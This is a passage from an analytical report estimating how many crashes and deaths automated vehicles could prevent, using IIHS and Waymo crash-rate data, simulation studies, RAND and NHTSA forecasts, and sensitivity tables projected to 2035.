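| 0.5 s | 6.1% | 0% |
| 1.0 s | 18.2% | 66% |
| 1.5 s | 38.7% | 84% |

The automated car is the same in every row. The share of collisions also depends on the following car's assumed brakes, falling from 34.5% with the weakest to 10.9% with the strongest. Across all 27 combinations of reaction time and braking, the share ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. The recordings contain no crashes, so they cannot show which combination is right.

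Such calculations can also make human drivers look worse than they are. In Laughter's calculation, the following driver holds a steady speed or keeps accelerating until the reaction time is over. A real driver might already have eased off the accelerator after noticing brake lights further ahead, or might steer around the car in front.

### Simulating mistakes on purpose

Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, propose adding human error directly to traffic simulations. They point out that simulators are designed to avoid crashes, and that the apparent crashes in their output come from inaccuracies in how the programs draw vehicle movements. Some of the conflicts with a time to collision of zero that Antonakaki and colleagues counted in Madrid could come from the same inaccuracies.

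The method simulates a driver who stops reacting for a set time and continues at the same speed. The program compares this driver's path with those of other vehicles and with obstacles beside the road, and records any crash. It can therefore include drivers who run a red light, drift into the wrong lane or leave the road. Ordinary conflict counts leave out single-vehicle crashes, which made up 31% of the crashes in NHTSA's survey.

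The program then scores each crash by its energy. If two cars of mass m collide and lock together, the crash absorbs

m(Δv)² / 4

where Δv is their relative speed. For two 1,500-kilogram cars, that is 1.5 kilojoules at 2 metres per second and 337.5 kilojoules at 30. These are the speeds of the two cars in the first section that had the same time to collision. An energy score separates them by a factor of 225.

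Astarita and Giofré report that early results agreed well with crash statistics. But the length of the simulated distraction can also decide the outcome. Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 5 m/s². A distracted follower hits it after 3.5 seconds, at a relative speed of 17 metres per second. A 4-second distraction therefore produces a severe crash in the simulation, while a 3-second distraction produces none, even though the follower is then 7.5 metres from a nearly stopped car and could not avoid hitting it.

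To estimate crashes per year, a researcher would also need to know how often drivers are distracted and for how long. If distraction is the only source of crashes in a simulation, replacing human drivers with computers that never get distracted will prevent 100% of the crashes. That result would follow from the design of the simulation, so it would not be evidence about automation.

### Errors that automation adds

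Automated vehicles also make mistakes. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the system struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of it, and then failed to take the right evasive action. These were errors of sensing, prediction and execution, and they included sensing even though IIHS's estimate assumes that computers will sense better than people.

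Other errors arise from how the user and the machine interact. *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022) warns of such errors and mentions several fatal crashes, starting in 2016, of Teslas with Autopilot switched on, a system that assists a driver who must keep watching the road. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites a test-track study in which people in partly automated cars looked away from the road and read more often than a comparison group. Fully driverless cars avoid this problem, but a forecast that includes partly automated cars should allow for it.

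Goodall also mentions hardware and software failures, such as a loss of steering control on a curve, and argues that even a faultless automated vehicle would sometimes crash. If it is waiting at a traffic light with cars on all sides, it cannot avoid a truck whose distracted driver is approaching from behind. That crash counts towards the 94% because the truck driver's error was the last event leading to it, but automating the car in front would not prevent it unless the truck were automated too.

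Estimates of the benefit usually leave out machine failures. IIHS notes that preventing even a third of crashes would require sensors that work perfectly and systems that never malfunction. The M1 motorway simulation described earlier made a similar assumption. Simulations of actual driving programs include machine errors but don't measure the human errors that automation would remove. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the programs collided several times per kilometre, but no human drove the same routes for comparison.

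### One fleet, three estimates

Suppose a region has 1,000 police-reported crashes a year, and automated vehicles then replace all the existing ones. The table shows how many crashes this fleet would prevent according to each estimate. The last two columns add 50 crashes a year caused by machine errors, a number invented for this example.

| Share of crashes credited to automation | Prevented | Remaining | Remaining with machine errors | Net reduction |
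|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (every crash with a driver-related critical reason) | 940 | 60 | 110 | 89% |
| 50% (overt human error) | 500 | 500 | 550 | 45% |
| 33% (sensing and incapacitation) | 330 | 670 | 720 | 28% |

The fleet prevents less than three times as many crashes under the highest estimate as under the lowest, but 11 times as many crashes remain under the lowest. Adding 50 crashes caused by machine errors raises the remaining total by 83% in the first row, compared with 7% in the last. Forecasts that use the 94% figure are therefore the most sensitive to machine errors, which they leave out.

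## What does the road record of driverless vehicles show?

The estimates in the previous section depend on assumptions about how many human errors a computer would avoid and how many new ones it would make. A count of crashes on real roads includes both effects. Waymo is the only American company that has published enough mileage for such a count. Its vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but they have not yet driven far enough to show how much they reduce deaths.

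### How IIHS counted the crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, the reports had to include even minor contacts. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that many do not report even those crashes. Directly comparing the two sets of reports would therefore make automated vehicles look worse than they are.

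Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property, cases in which a human was driving and events that were not crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on a parking-lot entrance. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors or well-known name. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if somebody complained of pain and then left the scene.

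They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups. Waymo vehicles without a human driver were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes, across about 50 million miles. The human comparison comes from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, across 222 billion miles. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
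|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75%. The human average gives more weight to Los Angeles than Waymo's mileage does, but this has little effect on the estimated reduction. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84 and the reduction 67%.

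The Austin result rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% below the human one.

The San Francisco result needs a different explanation, because 25 crashes are enough for a rough estimate of the rate. The human rate covers a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where denser traffic usually means more crashes. Police there also seem to record fewer minor crashes, since injury crashes make up 53% of the human total around San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate is 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, close to the reductions of 81% in Phoenix and 77% in Los Angeles.

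### How much depends on the coding

The comparison depends heavily on which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the IIHS result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is not a fair comparison because it counts every driverless-vehicle crash, however minor, but only the human crashes recorded by police. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they coded "no", and an error that large seems unlikely.

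Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16% of the "no" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes, and concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes rather than too few. But the "no" group is much larger, so its 16% amounts to about 92 crashes. In total, about 180 crashes showed such signs, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Police may attend a minor crash because it involves a robotaxi, so the comparison doesn't show whether the researchers counted too many crashes or too few. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion as the increase from 159 to 180, the reduction would be about 64%.

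Waymo's vehicles had 14 injury crashes, a rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. In another seven crashes, it is unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

Waymo vehicles hit another vehicle from behind twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven vehicles, although this difference could be due to chance. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more per mile than for human drivers, but three crashes are too few to support a conclusion.

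### What critics object to

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, criticises the amount of data cleaning and the very unequal mileage of the two groups. The coding table shows that the cleaning is a weakness, but the unequal mileage is not one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. In an example on Waymo's safety page, the company's vehicles have 34 airbag crashes in 71 million miles, and adding human driving beyond 100 million miles barely changes the confidence interval.

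In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, says the study leaves out unsafe driving that doesn't cause a crash, and gives the example of a traffic jam of robotaxis on the Fourth of July. *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a more serious case, in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 while children were boarding. A crash rate does not include this incident, although it could have ended in a death.

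The comparison is also with the average of all drivers, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. This is the right comparison for estimating how crashes would change if robotaxis replaced today's drivers. But it does not show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average does not by itself make a vehicle safe. Analysts also object that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

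Injuries fell partly because there were fewer people in the vehicles to be hurt, not only because of driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS count, 31 had nobody inside. Empty trips also add mileage. If a robotaxi drove two miles for every mile that a private car would have driven, a crash rate 80% lower per mile would reduce crashes per trip by only 60%.

### Waymo's figures for 271 million miles

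Waymo's own data are more recent and cover more than five times the distance. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a release of 24 September, Waymo (2026) estimates that using these vehicles instead of human drivers prevented 841 injury crashes. The estimate is based on an injury crash rate 82% below the human benchmark, which means about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

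| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving one vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo counts these crashes whoever was at fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, and includes only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi fleet reports every crash that involves one of its vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in one. Waymo then divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go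 unreported.

The last step adjusts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving downtown, human drivers with the same split would average 5.2. A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles would then be 81% below the human benchmark, instead of 64% below without the adjustment. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but it makes the result depend on estimates of how much people drive in each part of a city.

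The two sets of injury rates, per million miles, can be compared city by city:

| Area | Waymo, IIHS count | Humans, IIHS count | Waymo, own count | Humans, Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| All areas in each source | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's count of its own injury crashes is higher because it includes every alleged injury, while IIHS left out crashes that a person would probably not have reported. The human rates differ partly because Waymo's benchmarks are corrected for unreported crashes. The same correction brings the IIHS figures to 1.96 in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost identical to Waymo's benchmarks. But in San Francisco, the corrected IIHS figure is 1.87, and Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high.

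This benchmark greatly affects the number of crashes that Waymo claims to have prevented. San Francisco accounts for about 498 of the 841. With the corrected IIHS rate there, the total would fall to about 440, but the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 71%. The IIHS rate is probably too low for San Francisco's busy streets, so the true figures are likely to lie in between. The percentage is therefore much more reliable than the number.

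Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent, without any correction for unreported crashes of human-driven vehicles. This is a useful check because companies and drivers are less likely to leave such crashes unreported, and an empty vehicle's airbags can still deploy.

The method comes from a study of 56.7 million miles by a Waymo team, Kusano and colleagues (2025). Journal reviewers have examined the method, but Waymo has since added almost 215 million miles. The IIHS result is independent of Waymo's crash analysis, but it uses the Waymo mileage from the same study.

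The method leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data do not count untouched vehicles as involved. A robotaxi's crash rate therefore does not change if its behaviour contributes to a crash between two other cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo vehicle on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

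### Other operators

The other companies in the IIHS study do not publish comparable mileage, so nobody can compare their crash rates with Waymo's. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that IIHS counted as possibly police-reportable, 38 of them in 2023. Zoox had 10 possibly police-reportable crashes, including any with a human supervisor.

Tesla began its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period. Electrek puts Tesla's unsupervised driving at about 380,000 miles by July 2026. Human drivers would have one or two police-reported crashes over that distance at the rate in the IIHS study, so even a crash-free record would prove little. NHTSA's order does not apply to driving in China, so it provides no crash rates for Chinese robotaxis there.

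Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) identifies the lack of a common reporting method as the main obstacle to comparing companies. It quotes Waymo's description of its vehicles as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". In Waymo's own data to June 2026, the ratio is about 5.6 for all injury crashes and 19 for crashes with a serious injury or death, so even for one company the result depends on which crashes are counted. Companies with good records also have more reason to publish their mileage, so Waymo's results may be better than the industry average.

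### The fatal crashes so far

News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo vehicle. According to these reports, the Waymo vehicle did not initiate any of them.

In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. One person died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car; the Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a human safety driver.

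In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that had yielded to a pedestrian while turning right. According to Waymo, as reported by Boing Boing (2025), another vehicle struck the motorcyclist less than a second later. That vehicle's driver fled, and the police were searching for them.

In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV struck a man crossing the street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo car, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. In *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, Alvarez (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car had detected the man about 150 feet ahead and slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph before he hit its left rear side. The police found nobody at fault.

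### What the record can show about deaths

At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. But that rate is a poor benchmark for a fleet on city streets, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its vehicles. If two cars crash and one person dies, the national total rises by one death, but both cars were in a fatal crash.

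The IIHS data provide a better comparison. On city roads other than freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo's vehicles were in at least two over that distance. This count excludes the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city the data don't cover.

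If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes were the same as the human rate, it would have about a 6% chance of having two or fewer. If the count has missed a third crash, the chance of three or fewer would be 15%. If Waymo's true rate were 80% lower than the human rate, it would still have about a 34% chance of two or more. The record therefore suggests that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but not whether the reduction is small or very large. The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

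Waymo's data imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes are among the three, two of them were fatal, and nearly all of the reduction would be in serious injuries. Forecasters should therefore not apply the 95% to deaths.

Waymo has also used simulation to estimate how its software would affect traffic deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software could prevent many deaths, but past human crashes don't include new ones that the software might cause.

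### Automation without cooperation

The road record is best treated as a measure of automation alone. The vehicles do not drive in platoons, and TechSpot describes Waymo's as tracking their surroundings with their own lidar, radar and cameras. They can also ask a remote human agent for help in unusual situations. Neither IIHS nor Waymo attributes any of the fall in crashes to sensor data from other road users. The vehicles may still exchange such data, but so few other vehicles on American roads have V2X radios that messages from them could hardly explain a fall of 70 or 80%.

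A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 illustrates what shared data might add. A child ran into the road near a school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child. Newswav's *Waymo hits child near California elementary school in latest mishap* quotes the company as saying the car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge". The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation.

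At 17 mph, a warning half a second earlier would have given the car another 3.8 metres, about the distance it needs to stop with the emergency braking that Gamerdinger and colleagues assumed. Another vehicle or a roadside sensor would have had to see behind the SUV to send that warning.

Such cases make up a small part of the injury crashes that remain. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, about 31 were collisions at intersections or with pedestrians or cyclists, the types in which a hidden road user is most likely to matter. If shared data had prevented all 31, the total reduction would have risen from 82% to 85%. Almost half of the remaining crashes were front-to-rear. In most two-vehicle crashes of that type in the IIHS sample, another driver ran into the Waymo car, so a brake warning to the driver behind might prevent more of them than a better view for the robotaxi. This calculation leaves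 out human drivers, who have many more crashes at intersections and could also receive a robotaxi's detections.

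## How many deaths could automated vehicles prevent?

If automated vehicles did 3% of American driving in 2035, they might prevent about 430 deaths that year, a little over 1% of the total. With other defensible inputs, the figure could be as low as 40 or as high as 3,300. Published forecasts vary just as widely. The most uncertain input is the share of driving that automated vehicles will do.

### Injuries avoided by 2035

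A forecast by Armaan Malhotra, Avery Nathens and colleagues in Toronto, published in *JAMA Surgery* in December 2025, covers injuries on US roads, not deaths. According to Byford, in *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, automated vehicles in the least optimistic scenario cover 1% of the distance travelled and halve the risk of injury, which avoids more than 67,000 injuries over ten years. In the most optimistic scenario, they cover 10% by 2035 and reduce the risk by 80%, which avoids more than a million injuries.

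The second result is about 16 times the first because 10% is ten times 1%, and 80% is 1.6 times 50%. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the lower figure. Crashes injured about 2.44 million people in 2023, which would be 24.4 million over ten years at the same rate. If automated vehicles' share of travel rises in equal steps from 0.1% in the first year to 1% in the tenth, it averages 0.55%, and 24.4 million × 0.0055 × 0.5 is about 67,000.

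In *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*, Malhotra told Howe that the 80% figure comes from Waymo's public data and that the team also tested a more conservative 50%. The travel shares are scenarios that aren't based on comparable data. Waymo drove roughly 220 million driverless miles between January 2025 and June 2026, about 0.004% of US travel in that period. Even the low scenario assumes a share more than 200 times as large. Malhotra says reaching the high scenario would take "a monumental effort".

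In every scenario, injuries stayed within the confidence interval of the baseline forecast. If automated vehicles accounted for 10% of travel and had an 80% lower risk, injuries in 2035 would be 8% lower than without them. National totals can change by nearly that much in a single year for other reasons, as when deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025. The benefit could still be real, because automated vehicles would prevent about the same percentage of injuries whatever the baseline turned out to be, but nobody could confirm it from the national injury count alone.

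If the vehicles reduced deaths by the same percentage as injuries, they would prevent about 1,000 deaths over the decade in one scenario and about 16,000 in the other. Their record on the road does not yet show that deaths would fall by that percentage. Malhotra also points out that much of the data comes from big cities and may not apply to highways and rural areas.

### Three European cities with only automated cars

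The EU's LEVITATE project estimated how road safety would change if every car were connected and automated. In *Road safety related impacts within the Levitate project*, Weijermars, de Zwart and colleagues simulated road networks in Manchester, Leicester and Athens. They counted conflicts and converted them into crash rates using a method that accounts for each conflict's time to collision.

Conflicts per kilometre fell by almost 90% in all three networks. Crash rates fell by 87% in Manchester and 92% in Leicester, but by only 68% in Athens. About 10% of conflicts and 32% of crashes remained in Athens, so the average remaining conflict was about three times as likely to end in a crash as a conflict is today. Assuming that crashes fell as much as conflicts would have greatly overstated the benefit there.

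The simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists, so Weijermars and colleagues estimated their crashes separately. From the crash statistics of several countries, they assumed that the car is at fault in about 70% of crashes with people walking or cycling, and that automated cars would prevent all of these. In the other 30%, the car would brake sooner and hit the person at a lower speed. They concluded that automated cars would prevent 91% of fatal crashes of this kind. That implies that the lower speed prevents 70% of the remaining deaths:

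0.7 + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.91

The same calculation would give 85% if the car were at fault in only half of these crashes, and about 80% if automated cars prevented only half of the crashes in which the car is at fault. Like the 94% figure for human error, the 70% figure describes what drivers did wrong, not what a computer would have avoided. For example, a driver can be at fault for hitting a hidden pedestrian whom an automated car would not have detected either.

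For Athens, the project also estimated that car travel would rise by about 8%, while public transport use would fall by 6% and walking and cycling by 2%. With these changes included, crashes fall by 74% overall. The extra car travel alone would reduce the fall in crashes between vehicles from 68% to 65% (0.32 × 1.08 ≈ 0.35). The overall figure is higher because it includes pedestrians and cyclists. To reach 74%, the calculation seems to have used something close to the 91% for fatal crashes, although Weijermars and colleagues describe the result as a fall in crashes in general.

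The researchers call their results a rough estimate that nobody can yet check against real data. The calculations assume that the vehicles work perfectly and that nobody hacks them. These calculations also leave out goods vehicles, which had an unrealistically high share of the simulated conflicts. Because every simulated automated car is also connected, the results do not show how much automation and connectivity each contribute.

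### RAND's comparison of early and late deployment

In 2017, the American research institute RAND asked whether automated vehicles should go on sale when they are slightly safer than people or only when they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios:

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
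| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human | Almost perfect |
| Vehicles do 80% of US driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, automated vehicles are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Their small safety advantage at launch has little effect on total deaths because few people own one then. The 20-year delay results in 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. The number is so high because a delay leaves fewer automated vehicles in use in every later year, including years when they would otherwise do most of the driving.

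The model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) does not predict how fast automated vehicles will spread or improve. Users enter those numbers, along with the growth in travel and the future safety of ordinary cars. In all 500 scenarios Kalra and Groves examined, early deployment saved more lives in the long term. But Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the best time to deploy was probably somewhere between the early and late extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

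Neither scenario matches what has happened since. Consumers could not buy a driverless car in 2020, and the driverless cars now on the road belong to robotaxi fleets. Waymo's had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they do only a tiny fraction of US driving. Waymo reached this level of safety without the widespread use that RAND expected to speed up improvement. Traffic deaths were also lower in 2025 (36,640) than in 2016 (37,806), although automation contributed almost nothing to the difference. The example scenario had assumed that deaths would rise with travel if there were no automated vehicles.

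### Official estimates for warnings between cars

The US government's estimates for vehicle-to-vehicle radio cover human drivers, not automated vehicles. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) examined a proposal to require radios in all new light vehicles. It counted the benefit of warning drivers about cars approaching from the side at an intersection and about oncoming cars during a left turn. The cars would report only their own position and motion, so the estimate doesn't cover shared sensor data.

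| Years after the start | Light vehicles with a radio | Deaths prevented that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 23–31 |
| 10 | 56% | 244–332 |
| 20 | 91% | 789–1,087 |
| 30 | 99% | 955–1,321 |
| 40 | 100% | 987–1,365 |

In the tenth year, more than half of vehicles would have a radio, but the benefit would be only a quarter of its maximum. Both cars in an encounter need a radio, and at least one needs the warning software, which NHTSA expected carmakers to add more slowly than the radios.

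Even the maximum is only 3 to 4% of the 32,995 deaths in 2013, partly because the two warnings address crashes that cause a small share of deaths. An earlier NHTSA fact sheet estimated that the warnings could prevent about half of these crashes and save 780 to 1,080 lives a year, which implies that the crashes killed only about 1,600 to 2,200 people a year, or 5 to 6% of the total. *Feds Car to Car Tech Can Save Lives* gives a much wider range of 49 to 1,083, but the lower figure probably describes an early stage of adoption.

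When NHTSA announced the proposal, WardsAuto quoted the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, as saying the technology could prevent or reduce the severity of 80% of crashes that do not involve impaired drivers. The same article reports an estimate of about 1,080 lives saved a year. The 80% includes many kinds of crash, most of them not fatal, while the estimate of lives saved counts only the effect of two warnings.

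The timetable in the table never began because NHTSA withdrew the proposal. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2023) that the expected benefits were based on a type of radio that later rules had replaced. It still saw great promise in V2X but said that any new standard would need significant further analysis.

### A projection for 2035

The formula from the first section can turn such assumptions into a number of deaths. The middle values below give

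36,640 × 0.03 × 0.79 × 0.5 = 434 deaths prevented in 2035

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Deaths prevented | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of travel | 1% | 3% | 10% | 145–1,450 | 10 |
| Effectiveness | 20% | 50% | 80% | 170–690 | 4 |
| Addressable share | 58% | 79% | 95% | 320–520 | 1.6 |
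| Expected deaths | 32,744 | 36,640 | 43,230 | 390–510 | 1.3 |

With all four inputs at their lowest values, the vehicles prevent 38 deaths. With all four at their highest, they prevent about 3,290.

The travel shares of 1% and 10% come from the *JAMA Surgery* forecast. The effectiveness range has to be wider than the 50 to 80% used there for injuries, because Waymo's vehicles have been in very few fatal crashes. Even if the count of two is complete, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 96% reduction to an increase of about 20%. The range of 20 to 80% and its middle value are therefore judgements.

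The addressable shares come from NHTSA's count of deaths in 2024. Occupants of cars and light trucks made up 58%. Adding pedestrians and cyclists gives 79%, and adding motorcyclists gives 95%. The boundaries are rough, because trucks kill some of the pedestrians and many motorcycle crashes don't involve a car.

The share of crashes due to human error, whether estimated at 94%, a half or a third, would be the wrong addressable share here because Waymo's reduction is already an average over all its crashes, including those that no computer could have avoided. Multiplying the two would deduct the unavoidable crashes twice.

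For expected deaths, the projections use NHTSA's lowest, latest and highest annual totals from 2014 to 2025. This input affects the results least, but changes in annual deaths can still hide the effect of automation. NHTSA estimates that there were 425 fewer deaths in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, which is about as many as automated vehicles would prevent in all of 2035 under the middle projection.

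The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The share of travel ranks first only because it is the least certain input for 2035. If automated vehicles eventually did all the driving, effectiveness would matter most. They would prevent 5,800 deaths a year at 20% effectiveness and 23,200 at 80%.

The formula probably underestimates the benefit for crashes between two vehicles. If automated vehicles do 3% of the driving and mix at random with other traffic, 5.9% of vehicle pairs include at least one. Waymo's reduction applies to every crash involving one of its vehicles, so it covers all of those pairs. If half of the addressable deaths happened in two-vehicle crashes (an illustrative share), the middle estimate would rise from 434 to about 640.

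### Adding shared data without counting deaths twice

In the middle projection, 868 addressable deaths would have occurred on the travel that automated vehicles take over if humans had still been driving. Automation prevents 434 of these, so shared sensor data can prevent only some of the other 434.

Waymo's injury crashes give a rough upper limit on how many more deaths cooperative perception could prevent. About 17% of these crashes were of the types in which a hidden road user is most likely to matter. If the same percentage of the remaining deaths were of these types and cooperative perception prevented all of them, it would save another 74 lives. The combined effectiveness would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.83), or 58.5%, rather than 67%, because the 17% applies only to deaths that remain after the first 50% are prevented.

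The estimate of 74 deaths also depends on another participant always detecting the hidden person. If only automated vehicles share data and three other vehicles can see the person, the chance that at least one of the three is automated is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. The extra gain then falls to about six prevented deaths. Roadside sensors or data from ordinary cars could raise that number.

Human drivers could benefit more because they do the other 97% of the driving. NHTSA expected the two intersection warnings to prevent 0.7 to 1% of all deaths in the tenth year of its proposed requirement. That share of the 36,206 deaths left in the middle projection is roughly 270 to 360 a year, not far below the number that automation itself could prevent. But this estimate assumes that the warnings are required, which they are not, and that drivers respond to them.

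Driver assistance also prevents deaths that a forecast might credit to automation. *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies in an Uncertain Future* (Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues, 2023) estimates that features already on sale, such as automatic emergency braking, will prevent nearly 250,000 US traffic deaths from 2021 to 2050, or 22% of those that would otherwise occur. The estimate accounts for how many people buy the features and switch them on, and the researchers stress that it is very uncertain.

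The next table combines the three technologies at a later stage, when automated vehicles do half of all driving. It starts from the number of deaths in 2025 and uses the middle values for addressable share and effectiveness.

| Technology | Share of remaining deaths prevented | Deaths prevented | Deaths left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36,640 |
| Driver assistance | 22% | 8,061 | 28,579 |
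| Automation | 19.75% | 5,644 | 22,935 |
| Warnings between cars | 4% | 917 | 22,018 |

In total, 14,622 deaths would be prevented, or 40%. Adding the three percentages would give almost 46% and count about 2,100 deaths twice. Even 40% is probably too high, because some cars on the road in 2025 already had driver assistance and the starting figure already reflects part of its benefit. An automated vehicle also has less room to improve on a car that brakes by itself than on an older one.

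### How quickly vehicles can be replaced

NHTSA's radio proposal shows how slowly a requirement for new cars reaches the whole fleet. Every new light vehicle would have had a radio from the third year, yet NHTSA expected it to take about 20 years for 90% of light vehicles on the road to have one. It assumed that some cars last 30 years and some light trucks 37. Automated driving would spread more slowly if it were optional and cost more than a radio.

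Robotaxis can take over travel faster because each one drives much more than a private car. Ten per cent of US travel is about 332 billion miles a year. If each robotaxi drove 50,000 miles a year (an illustrative figure), about 6.6 million of them could cover that distance. That is less than 3% of the roughly 250 million light vehicles on the road. But robotaxis would drive some of those miles empty between passengers, and those miles replace no human driving.

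### Extra travel

Empty trips and new journeys both reduce the benefit. If each mile of human driving becomes k miles of automated driving, and automation reduces the death rate per mile by a fraction E, deaths on that travel change by a factor of

k × (1 − E)

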